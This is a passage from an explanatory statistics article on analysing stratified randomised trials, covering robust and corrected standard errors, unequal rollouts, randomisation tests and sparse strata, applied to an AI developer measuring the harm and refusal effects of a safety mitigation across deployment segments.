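Suppose the developer assigns users in blocks within strata, with equal arms, and then analyses the trial as if a coin flip had assigned each user. The estimate hardly changes, because every stratum has the same treated share. But the standard error is too large, because the coin-flip formula allows for draws in which one arm gets many more high-risk users than the other. Blocking rules out those draws, so the estimate varies less than the formula implies.

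Stratified block randomisation can make the results of the two arms positively correlated, which Kahan and Morris (2011), in *Stratified randomisation*, describe as a possible "hidden form of clustering". If a trial happens to enrol many severe cases, blocks put about half of them in each arm, so both arms do badly. The variance of the difference between the arms is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and an analysis that treats the arms as independent leaves out the covariance.

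The size of the error depends on how well the strata predict the outcome. If they account for a share *R*² of its variance, the coin-flip formula makes the standard error too large by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}.$$

A standard error that is too large pushes the false-positive rate below 5%, but it also reduces power, the probability that a trial detects an effect that exists. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* (Kahan, Jairath and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for MIST2, a trial which tested treatments for infected fluid around the lungs and balanced its arms on three factors. Ignoring those factors in the analysis made standard errors 14 to 15% too large and cut the false-positive rate to about 2.6%. Power was 59%, compared with 80% for an analysis that adjusted for them.

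By the formula above, the strata would need to explain nearly a quarter of the variance to inflate the standard errors that much. That inflation alone would lower power only from 80% to about 71%, so the adjusted analysis probably also gave more precise estimates. This would fit the main result of Kahan and colleagues, who simulated 12 outcomes from eight studies. Adjusting for known predictors of the outcome raised median power from 80% to 92.6%, whether or not the trial had stratified on them.

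A safety team would lose far less on its main outcome. Even with the fivefold difference in risk between segments in the earlier example, ignoring the segments inflates the standard error by less than 0.01%. The loss is larger for common outcomes. Suppose the trial also records whether each user meets a refusal, and that 10% do in half the segments and 50% in the other half. The segments then explain 19% of the variance. Ignoring them makes the standard error 11% too large and lowers the false-positive rate to about 2.9%, so the team would be less likely to notice that its mitigation also blocks legitimate requests.

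### What do clinical researchers do, and what do regulators want?

Medical trials routinely stratify their randomisation, but they have less often adjusted for the strata in the analysis. *Categorisation of continuous covariates for stratified randomisation* reports that 79 of 105 trials published in four leading journals over four months of 2022 used stratified randomisation. Kahan and colleagues cite a review in which 63% of trials balanced their arms on at least one factor, but only 26% of those properly accounted for the factors in the main analysis.

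Practice seems to have improved. Bruce, Juszczak and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of randomisation method use in RCTs*, found that 147 of 247 trials published in 2019 (60%) adjusted for all their balancing factors, compared with 14 of 41 (34%) in an earlier review of trials from 2010. Among the 2019 trials, 77% of those that balanced on patient characteristics such as disease severity adjusted for all of them, but only 41% of those that balanced on the hospital or clinic adjusted for it. Bruce and colleagues suggest that models become unstable when a trial has many centres and some recruit few patients. Deployment segments resemble hospitals in this respect, so an AI developer would face the same temptation to leave them out of the model.

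The international guideline ICH E9, which the US medicines regulator (the FDA) published in 1998, recommends that researchers account in the analysis for every factor on which they stratified. A European guideline that Australia's regulator also publishes, TGA (2024), recommends normally including stratification factors. Bruce and colleagues note that the European guidance allows researchers to leave out factors they chose only for administrative reasons, provided they justify doing so.

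The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) accepts an unadjusted estimate as the main result, but recommends a standard error that accounts for stratified randomisation. It warns that ignoring the stratification is likely to be too conservative. It also says researchers should write down the full procedure before they see any comparison between the arms. According to the agency, statisticians understand these methods best when the number of strata is small relative to the sample size. Drug companies that want to adjust for a factor with many levels, such as the study site, are asked to discuss their plans with the agency in advance.

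The FDA also warns about odds ratios, which analysts often use for yes-or-no outcomes. In its example, a drug raises the success rate from 33.3% to 80% in one half of the patients and from 4% to 25% in the other. The odds ratio is 8.0 in each half but 4.8 for everybody together, even though the randomisation is sound. Adding strata to a logistic regression therefore changes the quantity it estimates. Differences in rates don't have this problem, which is a good reason to use the stratified estimator. For a harm that affects 30 users in 100,000, the distinction hardly matters, because the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two harm rates.

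### Two regressions and their standard errors

In practice, most analysts adjust for strata by running a regression, and two versions are common. A regression with stratum indicators gives each stratum its own baseline, α<sub>g</sub>, but assumes a single effect, τ. For user *i* in stratum *g*, with *T<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 in the treatment arm and 0 in the control arm, it fits

$$Y_i=\alpha_g+\tau T_i+\text{error}.$$

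A fully interacted regression also gives each stratum its own effect:

$$Y_i=\alpha_g+\tau_g T_i+\text{error}.$$

The analyst then averages the estimated effects, weighting each stratum by its share of users. The result is exactly the stratified estimator.

Statistical software can compute "robust" standard errors for either regression. These allow outcomes to vary more in one arm or stratum than in another. Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2019), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Multiple Treatments*, showed that using them does not guarantee correct error rates for both regressions.

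Their assumptions are mild. Users must be independent random draws from a large population with a fixed number of strata. Assignment must depend only on a user's stratum and on chance, and the treated share in each stratum must approach its target as the trial grows. For the regression with stratum indicators, the target share must also be the same in every stratum. The regression equation doesn't have to describe the outcomes correctly. Blocks easily meet the condition on treated shares because the imbalance in a stratum can't exceed the size of the largest block, as Ye, Yi and Shao (2020) point out in *Inference on Average Treatment Effect under Minimization and Other Covariate-Adaptive Randomization Methods*.

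The results depend on two quantities. Let *p* be the treated share, *n* the number of users in the trial and *n<sub>g</sub>* the number in stratum *g*. Then

$$A=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{V_{t,g}}{p}+\frac{V_{c,g}}{1-p}\right),\qquad B=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(\tau_g-\tau)^2.$$

*A* comes from the variation of outcomes within strata, and *A*/*n* is Neyman's variance without its last term. *B* measures how much the average effect differs between strata. In a large trial with blocks, both regressions have a true variance of (*A* + *B*)/*n*. The usual robust variances are different:

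| Regression | True variance × *n* | Usual robust variance × *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum indicators | *A* + *B* | *A* + [1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3] *B* |
| Fully interacted | *A* + *B* | *A* |

With stratum indicators, the number in square brackets is 1 when half the users get the mitigation, so the robust variance is right. The number rises to 1.8 when the treated share is 30% and to 8.1 when it is 10%, which makes the test conservative. With the interacted regression, the robust variance leaves out *B*, so the test gives too many false positives whenever the average effect differs between strata, even if the arms are the same size.

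The correction is simple. The analyst takes the usual robust variance from the interacted regression and adds an estimate of *B*/*n*:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{corrected}}=\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{robust}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}(\hat{\tau}_g-\hat{\tau})^2.$$

Bugni and colleagues checked this in simulated trials with 500 participants, ten strata and no average effect, repeating each 10,000 times. They treated either 30% or 70% of each stratum, and in a further set of simulations they let the share vary from 20% in one stratum to 80% in another. With block randomisation and a nominal rate of 5%, the tests gave these false-positive rates:

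| Analysis | Same average effect in every stratum | Very different effects | Very different effects and treated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum indicators, usual robust errors | 4.9–5.1% | 1.5–2.2% | 48% |
| Stratum indicators, corrected errors | 4.9–5.1% | 5.1–5.8% | 66% |
| Interacted, usual robust errors | 5.0–5.2% | 19–31% | 18% |
| Interacted, corrected errors | 4.9–5.2% | 5.0–6.0% | 6.7% |

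The conservative test also had less power. In one setting with a true effect, the regression with stratum indicators detected the effect 21% of the time with the usual robust standard errors and 37% of the time with the corrected ones.

The false-positive rates of 19 to 31% come from simulations in which the effect varied enormously between strata relative to the noise in the outcomes. With a yes-or-no outcome, the effect can vary much less relative to the noise. Even if a mitigation raised the refusal rate from 50% to 90% in half the segments and lowered it from 50% to 10% in the other half, the uncorrected interacted regression with equal arms would have a false-positive rate of only about 8%. For rare harms, the correction makes almost no difference. If a mitigation cuts the harm rate from 10 to 8 per 100,000 in half the segments and from 50 to 40 in the others, leaving out *B* changes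 the standard error by less than one part in a million.

*Regression analysis for covariate-adaptive randomization* (Ma, Tu and Liu, 2020) recommends a regression with stratum indicators and the software's default standard errors when half the participants in every stratum get the treatment. Otherwise, it recommends the interacted regression with corrected standard errors. The default errors are risky with unequal arms because they effectively divide the variance of treated outcomes by the control share, and the variance of control outcomes by the treated share. If the smaller arm has more variable outcomes, the standard error is too small.

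Analysts should also consider whether to adjust for full strata or only for the factors that define them. A developer who forms segments from country, language, product and customer type could adjust for those four factors separately, which takes far fewer terms than one indicator per segment. In simulations in *Adjusting for multiple prognostic factors in the analysis of randomised trials*, this made false-positive rates too low after block randomisation when two factors interacted, meaning that their joint influence on the outcome differed from the sum of their separate influences. The problem did not appear in simulations based on the MIST2 data, so it isn't universal, but adjusting for full strata avoids it.

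### Why doesn't Neyman's guarantee cover the interacted regression?

The interacted regression with robust errors gives the same estimate as Neyman's method and, in large trials, almost the same standard error. Neyman's standard error is never too small on average, yet tests based on the regression can reject far too often. Both results hold because they are about different averages.

Neyman's guarantee applies to the users in the trial. The number of users in each stratum is fixed, and only who gets the mitigation is random. Bugni and colleagues treat those users as a random sample and draw inferences about the average effect in the population they came from, so the mix of strata in the sample is also random.

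Suppose a mitigation lowers some score by one point for consumers and raises it by one point for business users, and the population contains equal numbers of each. The average effect in the population is zero. A random sample of 500 might contain 270 consumers and 230 business users, which makes the average effect in the sample −0.08. Even a perfect measurement of the sample effect would then differ from the population effect by 0.08. Ye and colleagues separate the total error into two parts, one from comparing the arms within strata and one from the random sizes of the strata.

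The arithmetic fits together neatly. Let *W* be the variation of individual effects within strata, averaged over the strata. For the users in the trial, the true variance is (*A* − *W*)/*n*, by Neyman's formula. To generalise to the population, the analyst has to add the variance of the sample's own average effect. Individual effects vary by *W* within strata and *B* between them, so this is (*W* + *B*)/*n*. The sum is

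$$\frac{A-W}{n}+\frac{W+B}{n}=\frac{A+B}{n}.$$

A standard error based on *A* alone is therefore too large by *W* for the users in the trial and too small by *B* for the population.

Bugni and colleagues noticed that their variance differs from the one in a standard textbook by Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, which leaves out *B*. They suggest that fixing the strata's shares of the sample might reconcile the two.

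A developer usually has to decide whether to keep the mitigation for future users, so the average over the wider population is more relevant. But next year's users won't be a random sample from the same population as this year's. If the product spreads quickly in India, the mix of segments will change by far more than chance sampling allows for, and adding *B* won't account for that change. Reporting the effect by segment, so that others can reweight it, would help more. There is still little reason to leave *B* out, because adding it loses almost no precision when harms are rare.

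### The trap in an unequal rollout

Ignoring the strata is no longer conservative when a developer releases a mitigation faster in some segments than in others. As in the earlier two-segment example, it can make a mitigation with no effect look harmful. The error grows as the shares become more lopsided.

Suppose a developer tests a mitigation that does nothing, using two segments of a million users each. The harm rate is 10 per 100,000 in segment A, where the developer treats 10% of users, and 50 per 100,000 in segment B, where it treats 90%.

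| | Treated users | Harmed | Control users | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 100,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 90 |
| Segment B | 900,000 | 450 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 460 | 1,000,000 | 140 |

Pooling the segments gives a harm rate of 46 per 100,000 with the mitigation and 14 without it, so a useless mitigation appears to more than triple the harm rate. The difference of 32 has a naive standard error of about 2.4, which puts it 13 standard errors from zero. A trial with ten times as many users would make the false result look even more certain.

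The stratified estimator compares 10 with 10 and 50 with 50, so it again gives zero. Its standard error is 4.1 per 100,000, but would have been 2.4 if the developer had treated half of each segment. The lopsided shares therefore lose as much precision as excluding 64% of the users would.

Stratum indicators also give zero here, but not because they weight the segments by size. The regression in effect subtracts the stratum's treated share, *p<sub>g</sub>*, from each user's treatment indicator. Its estimate is

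$$\hat{\tau}=\frac{\sum_i (T_i-p_g)Y_i}{\sum_i (T_i-p_g)^2}.$$

In a stratum with *n<sub>g</sub>* users, the squared terms in the denominator add up to *n<sub>g</sub>p<sub>g</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>g</sub>*). The terms in the numerator add up to the same number multiplied by the difference between the arms. The regression is therefore an average of the differences within strata, with weights proportional to

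$$n_g\,p_g(1-p_g),$$

as Ma and colleagues also show. Treated shares of 10% and 90% both give *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.09, so two segments of equal size get equal weight, as they should. That is a coincidence of the numbers. And since the mitigation does nothing in either segment, any weights would give zero.

Now suppose the treated share is 10% in segment A and 50% in segment B, and the mitigation raises the harm rate in A from 10 to 16 per 100,000 but lowers it in B from 50 to 46. Across all users, it adds one harm per 100,000. The regression gives A a weight of 0.09 and B a weight of 0.25, or 26% and 74% of the total, so its estimate is −1.4 on average. The mitigation would appear to reduce harm when it actually increases it, and including more users would not correct the error.

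This is a realistic danger because a cautious developer will probably treat the fewest users in the segments where side effects seem most likely, and the regression then gives those segments the least weight.

The weights give the most precise estimate available if the effect is the same in every segment and outcomes are about equally variable. ICH E9 suggests starting with a model that has a single effect for all centres, although the FDA's text says that interpreting the main effect is controversial when effects truly differ. The same guideline favours trials whose centres don't vary too much in size, partly because different weightings then give more similar estimates. Developers can choose what share of each segment is treated, though not how large the segment is.

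In the last column of the simulation table, the regression with stratum indicators weights the strata wrongly, so it estimates a different average effect from the intended one. When the true average effect was zero, it found an effect in 48% of trials with the usual robust standard errors. Those errors happened to be too large, and correcting them raised the figure to 66%. When the true average effect was 0.2, the regression with the usual errors detected it only 1% of the time, presumably because the wrongly weighted average was then close to zero. Correcting the standard error doesn't change which average the regression estimates, so when treated shares differ between strata, the developer needs the stratified estimator, which the interacted regression provides.

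### Testing by drawing the assignments again

The standard errors above rely on large numbers, since they assume that the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution. A randomisation test needs no such assumption. For a trial in the user-level design with blocks of four, it works like this:

1. Calculate the stratified estimate from the real data.
2. Suppose that the mitigation changes nobody's outcome. Each user's recorded outcome would then have been the same in the other arm.
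3. Keep the outcomes as they are and draw new assignments by the trial's own procedure, choosing one of the six possible orders at random for every block.
4. Calculate the estimate that these assignments would have given, and repeat the draw 9,999 times.
5. Count how many of the 10,000 estimates, including the real one, are at least as far from zero as the real one. Their share of the total is the p-value.

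If the supposition in step 2 is true, the real assignment is one more draw from the same procedure, so its estimate has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%. This holds for any number of users and however rare the harm is. The FDA allows drug companies to use such tests, with or without adjustment for covariates.

An exact test can have no power if there are too few blocks. With two complete blocks of four, there are only 6 × 6 = 36 possible assignments. Swapping the arms in any assignment gives an estimate equally far from zero, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/36, or 5.6%, and the test can never reject at the 5% level. With three blocks there are 216 assignments, and the p-value can be as low as 2/216, or 0.9%.

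The new draws have to follow the original procedure. In the unequal rollout, shuffling all two million users together would typically give differences within a few harms per 100,000 of zero, so an analyst would conclude that a difference of 32 could not be chance. Shuffling within each segment, with 10% of users treated in A and 90% in B, would give a pooled difference of about 32 nearly every time. The real result would then look ordinary, but the pooled difference would still be a poor estimate of the effect.

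The test is exact for Fisher's hypothesis that the mitigation has no effect on any user. Neyman's hypothesis was that the effects average out to zero. The distinction matters for safety mitigations because one that protects some users and harms an equal number of others by the same amount satisfies Neyman's hypothesis but not Fisher's. Senn recounts how Neyman and Fisher argued in the 1930s over a related question, whether a treatment can be assumed to add the same amount to every unit's outcome.

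A randomisation test can mislead about the average. Suppose 10% of users get a mitigation and the outcome is the number of harmful replies each user receives. The mitigation leaves the average unchanged but concentrates the harmful replies on fewer people, so the variance among treated users is four times that among controls. In a large trial, a randomisation test based on the difference in means would reject the null hypothesis of no effect about 25% of the time. Rejecting would be correct, because the mitigation does have an effect, but a developer who read the result as a change in the average amount of harm would be wrong.

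Dividing each estimate by its own standard error before comparing them largely solves this problem in large trials, provided the standard error suits the design. The problem barely arises for a rare yes-or-no harm with equal arms, because the new draws vary about as much as Neyman's formula predicts. The developer will usually want the formula anyway, since a p-value doesn't show how many harms the mitigation prevented.

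## Do the guarantees hold when users are randomised within hundreds of segments?

In the invented example, with 10 million users in 400 segments, the guarantees hold for the average effect over all users. They depend mostly on the total number of users harmed, and very little on the number of segments those users belong to. Problems arise among the smallest segments, where an arm may contain a single user and many segments record no harm. This section covers only the user-level design.

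### What does a large-sample theorem guarantee?

Bugni and colleagues assumed a fixed number of strata, each of which grows as the trial grows, and newer work usually does the same. *On Efficient Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (Byambadalai, Hirata and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory from averages to whole distributions of outcomes, but for a finite number of strata that each hold a positive share of the population. *Assumption-lean covariate adjustment under covariate adaptive randomization when p = o(n)* (2025) lets the number of background variables grow with the trial but keeps the number of strata fixed. *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026), which deals with survival times, also keeps the number of strata fixed.

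These theorems show that the coverage of a 95% interval approaches 95% as the trial grows in the way they describe. They don't give the coverage at a particular size, such as 10 million users.

The same trial can also grow in more than one way. The developer could double the number of users in each of its 400 segments, or it could launch in new countries and might then have 800 segments no larger than before. A theorem about growing segments is a good guide if the segments are already large, but not if they hold four users each.

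The correction that Bugni and colleagues add to the variance shows how much this matters. Analysts calculate *B*, the variation in effects between strata, from noisy estimates that vary more than the true effects do. If outcomes are about equally variable everywhere, the noise inflates the estimate of *B* by roughly

$$A\times\frac{\text{number of strata}}{\text{number of users}},$$

where *A* is the variation within strata. With 400 strata and 10 million users, the excess is 0.004% of *A*. With four users per stratum it is 25% of *A*, which could make the standard error up to 12% too large.

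### Why the number of harmed users matters more than the number of segments

In *Regression-adjusted average treatment effect estimates in stratified randomized experiments*, Hanzhong Liu and Yuehan Yang proved that the stratified estimator approaches a normal distribution as the total number of users grows, whether the trial has a few large strata, thousands of small ones or a mixture. The treated share can differ between strata as long as it stays away from 0 and 100%. Like Neyman's guarantee, the result concerns the average effect on the users in the trial.

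Their main condition is that no single user's outcome may be extreme enough to dominate. For each arm, the analyst takes the largest squared gap between any user's outcome and the mean of that user's stratum, and compares it with the total variation within strata. With equal arms, one version of the condition is that

$$\frac{4\,\max_i\,(Y_i-\bar Y_{g(i)})^2}{\sum_g N_g V_g}$$

must be close to zero, where *g*(*i*) is the stratum of user *i*. For a rare yes-or-no harm, a harmed user is almost 1 away from the segment's mean, so the top line is about 4. The bottom line is about the number of users who would come to harm. The ratio is therefore 4/3,000, or 0.0013, for outcomes without the mitigation and 4/2,400, or 0.0017, for outcomes with it. The number of segments has dropped out.

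This is because randomising each harmed user is like flipping a coin. Suppose the mitigation does nothing, so the same 3,000 users come to harm whichever arm they are in. The difference between the arms then depends on how those users happened to be assigned, and it matters little whether they came from one segment or 400. With 3,000 flips, the usual test has a false-positive rate of 5.1%. With only 10 harmed users the rate would be 2.1%, because 10 flips have too few possible outcomes to produce a rate close to 5%.

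The condition can fail if the outcome is the number of harmful replies a user receives. Suppose four automated accounts receive 1,000 harmful replies each and about 3,000 other users receive one each. The result then depends mostly on which arms the four accounts land in. In one trial out of eight, all four land in the same arm, and a mitigation with no effect nearly always looks significant. The false-positive rate is therefore about 12%, even with 10 million users. With only one such account, the test would almost never reject the null hypothesis, because the account inflates the standard error as much as the difference. Developers can avoid both problems by counting harmed users instead of harmful replies, or by capping the replies counted per user, provided they decide this before the trial.

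Liu and Yang's variance estimate also requires at least two treated and two control users in every stratum. Neyman's formula uses the variation in outcomes within each arm, which can't be estimated from a single user. The smallest segment in the invented example easily meets this requirement, with 3,800 users, or 1,900 in each arm. If a cautious developer treated only 1% of users, that segment would still have 38 treated users.

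Many small segments will have no harmed users in one arm, so the estimated variance for that arm will be zero. This is too low, but the estimates from segments with unusually many harmed users are too high, and the errors cancel on average. The overall standard error is based on about 2,700 harmed users, so chance would typically change it by only about 1%.

The guarantee applies to the average over all segments but not to each segment, because this cancelling doesn't happen within a single segment. In more than a third of trials, nobody in the smallest segment would come to harm in either arm, and the formula would then give a confidence interval of zero width for that segment.

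### What if an arm contains only one user?

A developer might want to make every business customer a separate stratum, so that each customer gets the same share of treated users. Suppose the trial includes 1,000 small customers with four users each, and treats one user per customer. Each stratum then has only one treated user, who can't be compared with another treated user in the same stratum.

In this example, the outcome is whether a user gets a refusal. Half the customers are law firms, where the mitigation raises the refusal rate from 50% to 80%, and half are software firms, where it lowers the rate from 50% to 20%, so the average effect is zero. The estimated effect for one customer has a sampling variance of 0.243, of which 0.16 comes from the treated user and 0.083 from the three controls. If the analyst's software enters zero for the variance it can't calculate from a single treated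 user, the estimated variance is only 0.083 and the false-positive rate is about 25%.

The standard solution is to look at how much the estimated effects vary from one customer to another. For *G* strata of equal size, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(\hat\tau_g-\hat\tau)^2.$$

Estimated effects vary across strata because of noise and because the true effects differ, and the formula counts both. It is therefore conservative for the users in the trial unless the average effect is the same in every stratum. In the example, the real differences between law firms and software firms add 0.09 to the 0.243, which makes the standard error about 17% too large.

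Some of that excess is avoidable. Fogarty (2017), in *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments*, regresses the strata's estimated effects on their average characteristics and calculates the standard error from only the variation the regression leaves unexplained. In the example, a regression on industry removes the whole 0.09. The standard error stays conservative even if the regression equation is wrong, and in large trials it is never larger than the simple formula's. Fogarty assumes that stratum sizes have an upper limit and that extreme outcomes are rare enough for average fourth powers to stay bounded.

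But Fogarty warns that the adjusted standard error may be too small if the developer wants to generalise to a wider population. Suppose the 1,000 customers are a random sample of all small customers. The 0.09 is then the same kind of uncertainty as *B*, so the analyst shouldn't remove it. The adjusted standard error would be 15% too small, giving a false-positive rate of about 9%, while the simple formula would be about right.

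#### Mixing large and tiny strata

Most deployments would have both huge consumer segments and business customers with very few users. For such mixtures, Pashley and Miratrix (2017), in *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs*, estimate the variance separately for two groups of strata. They use Neyman's formula for strata with at least two users in each arm, and the variation between strata for the rest. They then add the two estimates, each multiplied by the square of its group's share of all users.

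The small strata will usually differ in size. Researchers can group them by size and apply the simple formula to each group, but this requires at least two strata of every size. Pashley and Miratrix also derive a single formula for all the small strata together, which works if each stratum holds less than half of the users in small strata. Both methods are conservative for the users in the trial. With random sampling from a wider population, the direction of the error depends on how the sampling works, so Pashley and Miratrix advise against assuming a sampling model just for convenience.

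If the 1,000 small customers were added to the 10 million users in the invented example, they would contribute less than 0.1% of the variance of the overall refusal estimate, so any of these methods would do. The choice of method matters when a trial contains only business customers, or when the developer wants a separate estimate for the small ones.

Using the variation between strata to estimate the standard error for the large segments too would be a serious mistake, and Pashley and Miratrix advise against it. Suppose the mitigation raised refusals by 30 percentage points in some of the 400 segments and lowered them by 30 points in others, so that the average effect was near zero. Neyman's formula would give a standard error of about 0.03 points. The formula based on variation between segments would give roughly 6 points, because it counts the real differences between segments as noise.

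Wang, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Rerandomization in stratified randomized experiments*, prove that the combined method's estimate approaches a normal distribution whatever the number or size of the strata, and that an interval using the combined variance is conservative in large trials. Their result also covers several outcomes at once, such as harms and refusals.

#### Comparing similar customers

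The newest work on single-user arms compares each stratum with similar strata. In *Graph-Laplacian Variance Estimators for Finely Stratified Experiments*, Bai, Romano and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, an ordinary 95% interval has at least 95% coverage in large trials if and only if its variance estimate is not too small on average. They then study a family of estimates that always meet this condition when strata are of equal size.

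In the simplest version, the analyst pairs similar strata and averages the squared differences between their estimated effects. The excess in the estimated variance depends only on how much the true effects differ within pairs. In the example, the excess is zero if the analyst pairs law firms with law firms and software firms with software firms. If every pair contains a law firm and a software firm, the excess is 0.18, twice that of the simple formula, and the standard error is 32% too large. Bai and colleagues prove that the excess can't be more than double that of the simple formula, apart from a small correction for the number of strata.

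They also propose a compromise that spreads each stratum's comparisons over several similar strata. In simulations with 100 to 500 units in pairs, close pairing gave the shortest intervals when effects varied smoothly with the known characteristics, the simple formula did when the researchers chose effects to make pairing perform badly, and the compromise did in intermediate cases. All three methods err towards intervals that are too wide, so a developer who pairs customers badly loses power but doesn't get more false positives. This no longer holds if the analyst matches each stratum to its nearest neighbour independently. A stratum that isn't the nearest neighbour of any other then counts for only half as much as it should, and the standard error can be too small.

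Missing outcomes are harder to handle when strata are tiny. Suppose the developer measures harm by a survey, and 90% of controls answer it but only 85.5% of treated users do. If the mitigation discourages some people from answering and encourages no one, a common method can find a range for the effect on those who would answer in either arm. It discards the highest 5% of the controls' answers to get one end of the range, and the lowest 5% to get the other. This can't be done within a stratum that has only three controls. Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom (2026), in *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, solve this for trials with unequal treated shares by weighting each user by the inverse of their assignment probability and discarding one overall percentage across the whole trial. Their main theory assumes that users in the same stratum become more alike as the trial grows.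 This doesn't suit strata defined only by a label, such as a school or a customer's name, so they give a separate proof for those, with somewhat similar results.

### What if nobody in a segment comes to harm?

Even large segments can have too few harmed users for some methods. If the mitigation cuts the harm rate from 30 to 24 per 100,000 in every segment of the invented example, about 57 of the 400 segments will have no harmed users in either arm, and about 200 will have none in at least one arm. Four segments of 3,800 users, with 1,900 in each arm, might look like this:

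| Segment | Harmed controls | Harmed treated users | Ratio of harm rates | Difference per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −53 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −53 |
| C | 0 | 1 | undefined | +53 |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | −13 |

An analyst who averages the ratios has to leave out C and D, and gets 0.25. The mitigation seems to prevent three quarters of the harm, whereas the pooled figures suggest it prevents a third. Leaving out C is especially misleading because it is the only segment where the treated users did worse. Some analysts add half an event to every cell to avoid dividing by zero, but this gives D a ratio of 1, as if D were evidence that the mitigation doesn't work. Averaging the differences gives −13, the same as pooling.

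Logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes, has related problems. A model with a separate baseline and effect for each segment has 800 parameters. If an arm has no harmed users in a segment, the best-fitting log odds for that arm are minus infinity, so the software either fails or returns a large estimate with an enormous standard error.

A model with 400 baselines and one shared odds ratio avoids most of those infinities, but it can be badly biased when strata are tiny. With one treated and one control user per stratum, the estimate tends towards the square of the true odds ratio, so a true value of 0.5 is estimated as near 0.25, however many pairs there are. This bias shouldn't affect the 400 segments, because with a rare harm and thousands of users per segment, logistic regression behaves almost like Poisson regression, which doesn't have it.

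#### The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference

Medical statisticians often pool sparse strata with the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference, a weighted average of the differences within strata:

$$\hat\delta_{MH}=\frac{\sum_g w_g(\bar Y_{t,g}-\bar Y_{c,g})}{\sum_g w_g},\qquad w_g=\frac{N_{t,g}N_{c,g}}{N_g}.$$

It never divides by a count of harmed users, so segment D contributes a difference of zero. A stratum with users in only one arm gets a weight of zero, and a stratum split unevenly between the arms gets less weight than an evenly split one of the same size.

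If the treated share is the same in every stratum, the Mantel-Haenszel weights are proportional to stratum size and the estimator is the same as the stratified estimator. If the shares differ, the weights are *N<sub>g</sub>p<sub>g</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>g</sub>*), as in the regression with stratum indicators, so the Mantel-Haenszel estimate can just as easily make a harmful mitigation look protective.

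*Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method works even when the risk difference varies between strata. Statisticians long thought the difference had to be the same in every stratum, and the FDA's 2023 guidance still describes the method that way. When effects vary, the method estimates an average of the strata's effects, with the weights above. It also estimates the average treatment effect in the wider population if every participant has the same chance of treatment. With many small strata, the population result also requires that effects don't vary too much and that a few strata don't account for most of the variation. In the paper's simulations, the method still worked when effects had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

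As with the regressions, each of these two averages needs its own standard error. Qiu and colleagues found problems with the older formulas. Greenland and Robins's (1985) formula divides by the number of people in an arm instead of one fewer. This makes the variance 20% too small in an arm of five patients, but only 0.05% too small in an arm of 1,900 users. Sato and colleagues' (1989) formula, the default in the statistical package SAS, assumes the effect is the same in every segment. When effects varied greatly, its intervals covered the weighted average about 97.5% of the time, and it had up to 8% less power than the new formula.

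*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) agrees that the choice of standard error depends on which average is being estimated, but considers Sato's formula appropriate for the average over the strata in the trial. Qiu and colleagues' simulations are a good reason to prefer their formula when effects may differ, especially since it lost no noticeable power when effects were equal.

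They also tested a popular alternative called G-computation, which fits a logistic regression, predicts everyone's outcome with and without treatment, and averages the difference. Its estimates were accurate, but with 500 patients and many small strata, the coverage of its 95% intervals fell as low as 91.9%. The strata weren't extremely small, averaging about 17 patients each in one set-up with 30 strata.

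Many trials report a p-value from the Mantel-Haenszel test and a confidence interval from another method. The test is designed for the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect in any stratum, so it can have the wrong false-positive rate when used to test whether the average effect is zero. Qiu and colleagues recommend using one estimate and one standard error for both, so that the p-value and interval are always consistent.

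Their theory doesn't formally cover the harms in the invented example, because it assumes that the probability of the outcome stays away from zero. Their simulated outcomes were also common, and they leave rare outcomes for later work. This gap probably doesn't matter in a trial with thousands of harmed users and the same treated share in every segment, because the estimate is then the stratified one, which Liu and Yang's condition already covers. It could matter in a trial with 20 harmed users, where a randomisation test within segments is safer.

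### Which small segments should the developer merge?

Some merging is sensible when segments are so small that an arm might end up with fewer than two users. Qiu and colleagues advise against very fine strata for this reason, and support the common practice of pooling small ones in the analysis. A workable rule for a trial that assigns users by hash has three steps:

1. Use recent traffic to forecast how many users each segment will have in its smaller arm.
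2. If the forecast is below 15, merge the segment with a similar one that has the same treated share, and repeat until every forecast is at least 15.
3. Write down the merged list, and a fallback for any stratum that still has fewer than two users in an arm, before assigning the first user.

The threshold is 15 because an arm can get fewer users than expected by chance. An arm that should get 15 users will get fewer than two about once in 200,000 times, so the chance of this happening in at least one of 400 such segments is 0.2%. With a threshold of 10, that chance would be 18%. With blocks of four and equal arms, one completed block is enough to give each arm two users, so the developer can use a lower threshold.

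In the invented example, the rule would merge no segments if the developer treated half the users, or even 1%. If the first stage of a rollout treated only 0.1%, the 299 segments (of 400) with fewer than 15,000 users would fall below the threshold. The rule must require equal treated shares, because merging segments with different shares would bring back the false effects of the unequal rollout.

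Merged segments should be ones where the mitigation is likely to work the same way, not just ones with similar harm rates. For an output classifier, that probably means merging countries that share a language before merging languages within a country. A classifier trained mostly on English might do nothing in Icelandic. If the developer merges the Icelandic segment with nine English-language segments of the same size, an effect of −6 per 100,000 in the English-language segments becomes −5.4 in the merged one, and nobody would notice the failure in Icelandic.

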